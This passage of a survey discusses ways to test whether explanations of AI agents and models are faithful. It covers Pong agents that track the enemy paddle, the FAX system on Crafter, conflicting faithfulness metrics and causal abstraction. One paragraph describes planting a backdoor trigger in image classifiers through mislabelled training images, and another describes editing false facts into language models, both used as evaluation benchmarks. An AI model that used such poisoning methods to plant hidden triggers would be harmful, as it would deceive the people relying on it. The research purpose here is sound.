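| 70 | up | down | down | either |
| 90 | down | down | down | either |

The gap between the ball and the enemy is 30 in every row, so the four frames are unusual in the same way. If the agent makes the right move in the first and last rows, the gap alone does not confuse it. The paddle height at which the agent switches from up to down then shows how much it relies on each cue. If it aims for a weighted average of the two positions, with weight w on the ball and 1 − w on the enemy, it switches at 50 + 30w. An agent that becomes confused only when the two cues call for different moves would have no clear switching point between 50 and 80.

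This calculation assumes that the agent aims for a weighted average of the two heights. Repeating the test with other positions and ball speeds would show whether that assumption holds. Several other controls can help:

- Frames from normal play in which the agent's paddle happens to lie between the ball and the enemy need no editing. They are rare, but the agent's moves in them should match its moves in the edited frames.
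- The Pong variants listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* include two in which the ball drifts up or down. The ball's path is unusual but nothing stops the enemy from following it. An agent that also collapses here may be easily disturbed in general.
- The researcher can run the same test on an agent that never received the enemy's position, such as the repaired SCoBots agent, and on one that receives the enemy's position but not the ball's. If the test does not give the expected answers for these two, something is wrong with the test.
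- A new agent can train against an enemy that often moves away from the ball. If it learns to play well, the unusual frames contain enough information for good play.

*JAXtari* includes a Pong variant called random_enemy that could serve for the last control. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a similar comparison in a custom version of Pong. One opponent followed the ball when it was coming towards the opponent and moved up or down at random when it was heading towards the agent. Against this opponent, a small network with 200 hidden units never scored above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training. The researchers also trained agents against an opponent that always followed the ball, and suspected that these agents generalised poorly because they used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. Retraining can show that the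 opponent's behaviour affects what agents learn, but it produces a different agent, so the original still needs its own test.

### Predicting actions from an explanation

In a simulation test, someone reads an explanation and predicts what the agent will do in a new state. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests asking people to predict the agent's next action, its final goal or its goal for the next few steps. One reason to ask about the next few steps is that an explanation may already state the next action or the final goal. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests of whether explanations helped people predict agents' actions in a grid world and in Crafter, an open-world survival game. The researchers checked faithfulness separately, by computation.

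*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human reader with a language model. Its benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has three agents trained in Crafter with different rewards. Diamond Seeker looks for diamonds, Item Hoarder collects as many items as it can, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios combines one agent, one game state and one question, such as "Why does the model collect wood?" Two agents can choose the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain their choices.

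To score an explanation, the evaluating language model writes five tests of the explanation's claims. Each test consists of a claim, a change to the game state and a prediction of what the agent will then do. A program makes the change and runs the agent. The score is the share of the five predictions that match the agent's real actions, so the language model does not judge the results.

Kim and colleagues also built FAX, a system that writes explanations in natural language and checks them before showing them to the user. It works in five stages:

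1. A language model decides what information it needs to answer the question.
2. It calls explanation tools, which include Shapley values, counterfactual states and a summary of important moments.
3. It writes a draft.
4. It splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the state or searching for counterfactual states, with up to three tests per claim.
5. It writes the final answer, keeps the claims that passed, removes or rewrites those that failed, and leaves out or qualifies the rest.

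For example, a draft explanation might be that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, that is evidence against the explanation.

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
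| Stages 1 to 3 only | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The best baseline was the raw output of the tools, which scored 0.20 but was hard to read. The language-model baselines wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but their predictions were wrong more than 80 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues rescored three versions that started from the same drafts. FAX scored 0.40, while the unrevised drafts and the drafts that the model revised after reflecting on them both scored 0.18. FAX scored higher than the reflection version in 34 of the 41 scenarios. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from running the agent, since rewriting alone had no effect.

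The score has several weaknesses, some of which Kim and colleagues point out. Each explanation determines its own tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. FAX's explanations may also report the results of edits FAX has already tried, and the evaluator could then repeat one of those edits and copy the reported result. Kim and colleagues gave less credit for such copying in separate tests on tabular data, but they describe no such correction for the Crafter score. They also did not test whether a system could do as well using the same number of extra agent runs without aiming them at particular claims.

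The result also depends on the evaluator. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28, although it stayed ahead of the baselines. The main evaluator was the same model that wrote the explanations, and no people took part. A useful comparison would be an evaluator that always predicts the agent's action will stay the same, because many edits may not change it.

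Tests on tabular data show how general knowledge can produce a high score on a faithfulness test. Kim and colleagues used models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, and asked whether an edit would raise or lower the predicted probability. Guessing scores about 0.5. A language model with no access to these models scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70. They then retrained each model without its most important feature. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71.

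FAX needs an input it can edit meaningfully. The Crafter agents received lists of facts about the game, which FAX could change through 104 named features, so the results do not show how well it would work for an agent that receives only pixels. Even with such a list, someone has to propose the right claim. In Pong, unless the draft mentioned the enemy, FAX could not test whether the agent follows it.

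### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Two researchers can test the same explanations on the same model and disagree about which is the most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example with four features, each on or off. The model's score is 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, each of which gives every feature a number:

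| Explanation | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the explanation's numbers and the real drops in the score, here with one feature removed at a time. The top explanation matches all four drops, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1. Of the three pairs, removing features 3 and 4 causes the largest drop, even though each matters little alone. A different explanation scores best on each measure, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three explanations in opposite orders.

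These calculations are all correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims, and that when an explanation is a list of numbers, it is unclear which claim is being made. The numbers could mean how much the score drops when one feature changes, which features the model needs, or which features are enough. The researchers rewrote eight published measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. The measures differ in these choices even when they share the aim of describing the model accurately.

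They think the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice, and their case study is letters that tell people why a bank refused them credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would not learn from the letter that it was worth checking.

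Measuring single changes is not always better. If either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, removing just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit, as with the jumping agent's pit and enemy. Shanklin and colleagues studied explanations of single predictions, not of agents, but agents can combine cues in both of these ways. For Pong, it is therefore better to state the claim before choosing the measure. "The agent moves towards the enemy's height" predicts a particular move in each of the four cases, while "the enemy has an importance of 0.4" does not.

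### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also test a measure of faithfulness on models for which they already know the right explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) planted false facts in language models. In one example, they edited one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good measure should score "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer" as an explanation of the first copy's answer.

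Zaman and Srivastava counted how often seven measures ranked such pairs correctly, using two language models and four tasks. No measure beat the 50% expected by chance on every task with both models. The most reliable one checks whether the answer stays the same after someone rephrases the model's written reasoning. It did significantly better than chance in five of the eight model-task combinations.

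Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer, was right in less than 8 percent of pairs. Both explanations in a pair lead the reader to expect "no", so they usually tie, and the study counts ties as failures. The low score therefore doesn't mean that simulatability rated the false explanations higher. A test limited to the original question has the same problem as normal play in Pong, where two policies choose the same move for different reasons. New questions or altered states could reveal the difference, and Kim and colleagues' version of the test works this way.

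It was also not always certain that the planted answers were correct. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities that the edited models assigned to the true and false explanations. In the analogy task, the supposedly true explanation received the higher probability less than half the time, so some edits may not have worked as intended. Some measures also cut the model's reasoning short, which can leave incomplete sentences that the model handles poorly.

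*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests relevance maps on image classifiers with a planted cause. The researchers added a faint pattern to some training images and gave those images a false label. This gave the trained network a backdoor, meaning that it chose the false label whenever the pattern was present. A good relevance map for the false label should highlight the pattern. To check this, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the map was right, the pattern disappeared and the network returned to the correct label.

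Yang and colleagues argue that a fair test should leave the network unchanged, avoid unusual inputs, have a known answer and respond to small differences between maps. Their replacement pixels come from a real image, which reduces the problem of unusual inputs but does not remove it. Among the nine methods they tested, those based on plain gradients tended to do best, while those that average gradients along a path gave more consistent results across datasets. Making the pattern more visible did not make the maps better at locating it. The study left out perturbation methods and layer-wise relevance propagation, so it does not rank many of the maps researchers make of game-playing agents.

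These experiments used language and image models. In the closest example with agents, Greydanus and colleagues trained Atari agents with hint pixels. A hint pixel and a backdoor pattern are each a single cue, so neither tests whether a method can show how a model combines several cues.

### Matching an explanation to the network's calculation

Two networks can choose the same actions but calculate them differently. Causal abstraction is a way to test an explanation of the calculation, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for research on networks' internal workings. The researcher writes the explanation as a small causal model, with variables such as the ball's height and the paddle's height. The researcher also specifies an alignment, which pairs each variable with the part of the network's activity that should hold it.

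The main test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then runs it on the base again with the activity for one variable copied from the source run. The researcher makes the same swap in the small model and checks whether the two outputs match.

Suppose the explanation is that a Pong network moves its paddle up when the ball's height minus the paddle's height is positive. The table shows what should happen if we swap the activity that supposedly holds the ball's height.

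| Run | Ball | Paddle | Difference | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 44 | 6 | up |
| Source | 30 | 20 | 10 | up |
| Base with the ball's height from the source | 30 | 44 | −14 | down |

The network chose "up" in both original runs, so activity that only stored the decision to go up could not produce "down" after the swap. But the activity might hold the enemy's height instead of the ball's, since the two are normally almost equal. An altered source state, for example with the ball at 30 and the enemy at 60, would distinguish the two. If the activity holds the enemy's height and the network compares it with the paddle's, the difference after the swap is 60 − 44 = 16, and the agent still moves up.

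*Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, uses the share of swaps with matching outputs as a score:

interchange intervention accuracy = matching outputs / all swaps tested

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) pairs each variable with a set of directions in the network's activity instead of with single units, because a network may spread one variable over many units. It gives an example in which the same swap leads to different outputs in the network and the small model. Such a mismatch rules out the explanation only for the chosen pairing, because the network may represent the variable somewhere else.

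A match can also be misleading, because a computer that searches through enough possible alignments may find one that fits the swaps used in training without reflecting how the network works. Researchers can guard against this by testing the alignment on new inputs and by repeating the search on a network with random weights, where a good match would be a warning sign. Swapping can also create combinations of activity that the network never produces in normal play. The same problem arose in the Sokoban studies when researchers edited the network's plans.

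*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies a similar standard to agents. It describes reducing a detailed causal model to one with a few variables. The small model is good if changing the detailed model and then summarising the outcome gives the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding change in the small model. The researchers call this interventional consistency.

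Researchers can also use interchange interventions to produce networks that combine cues in a known way, which hint pixels and backdoors do not allow. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes training a network so that its outputs after swaps match those of a chosen causal model. A researcher could try to use this method to train one Pong network to subtract the paddle's height from the ball's and another to subtract the paddle's height from the enemy's. Any explanation method meant to show how an agent combines objects should then be able to distinguish the two networks.
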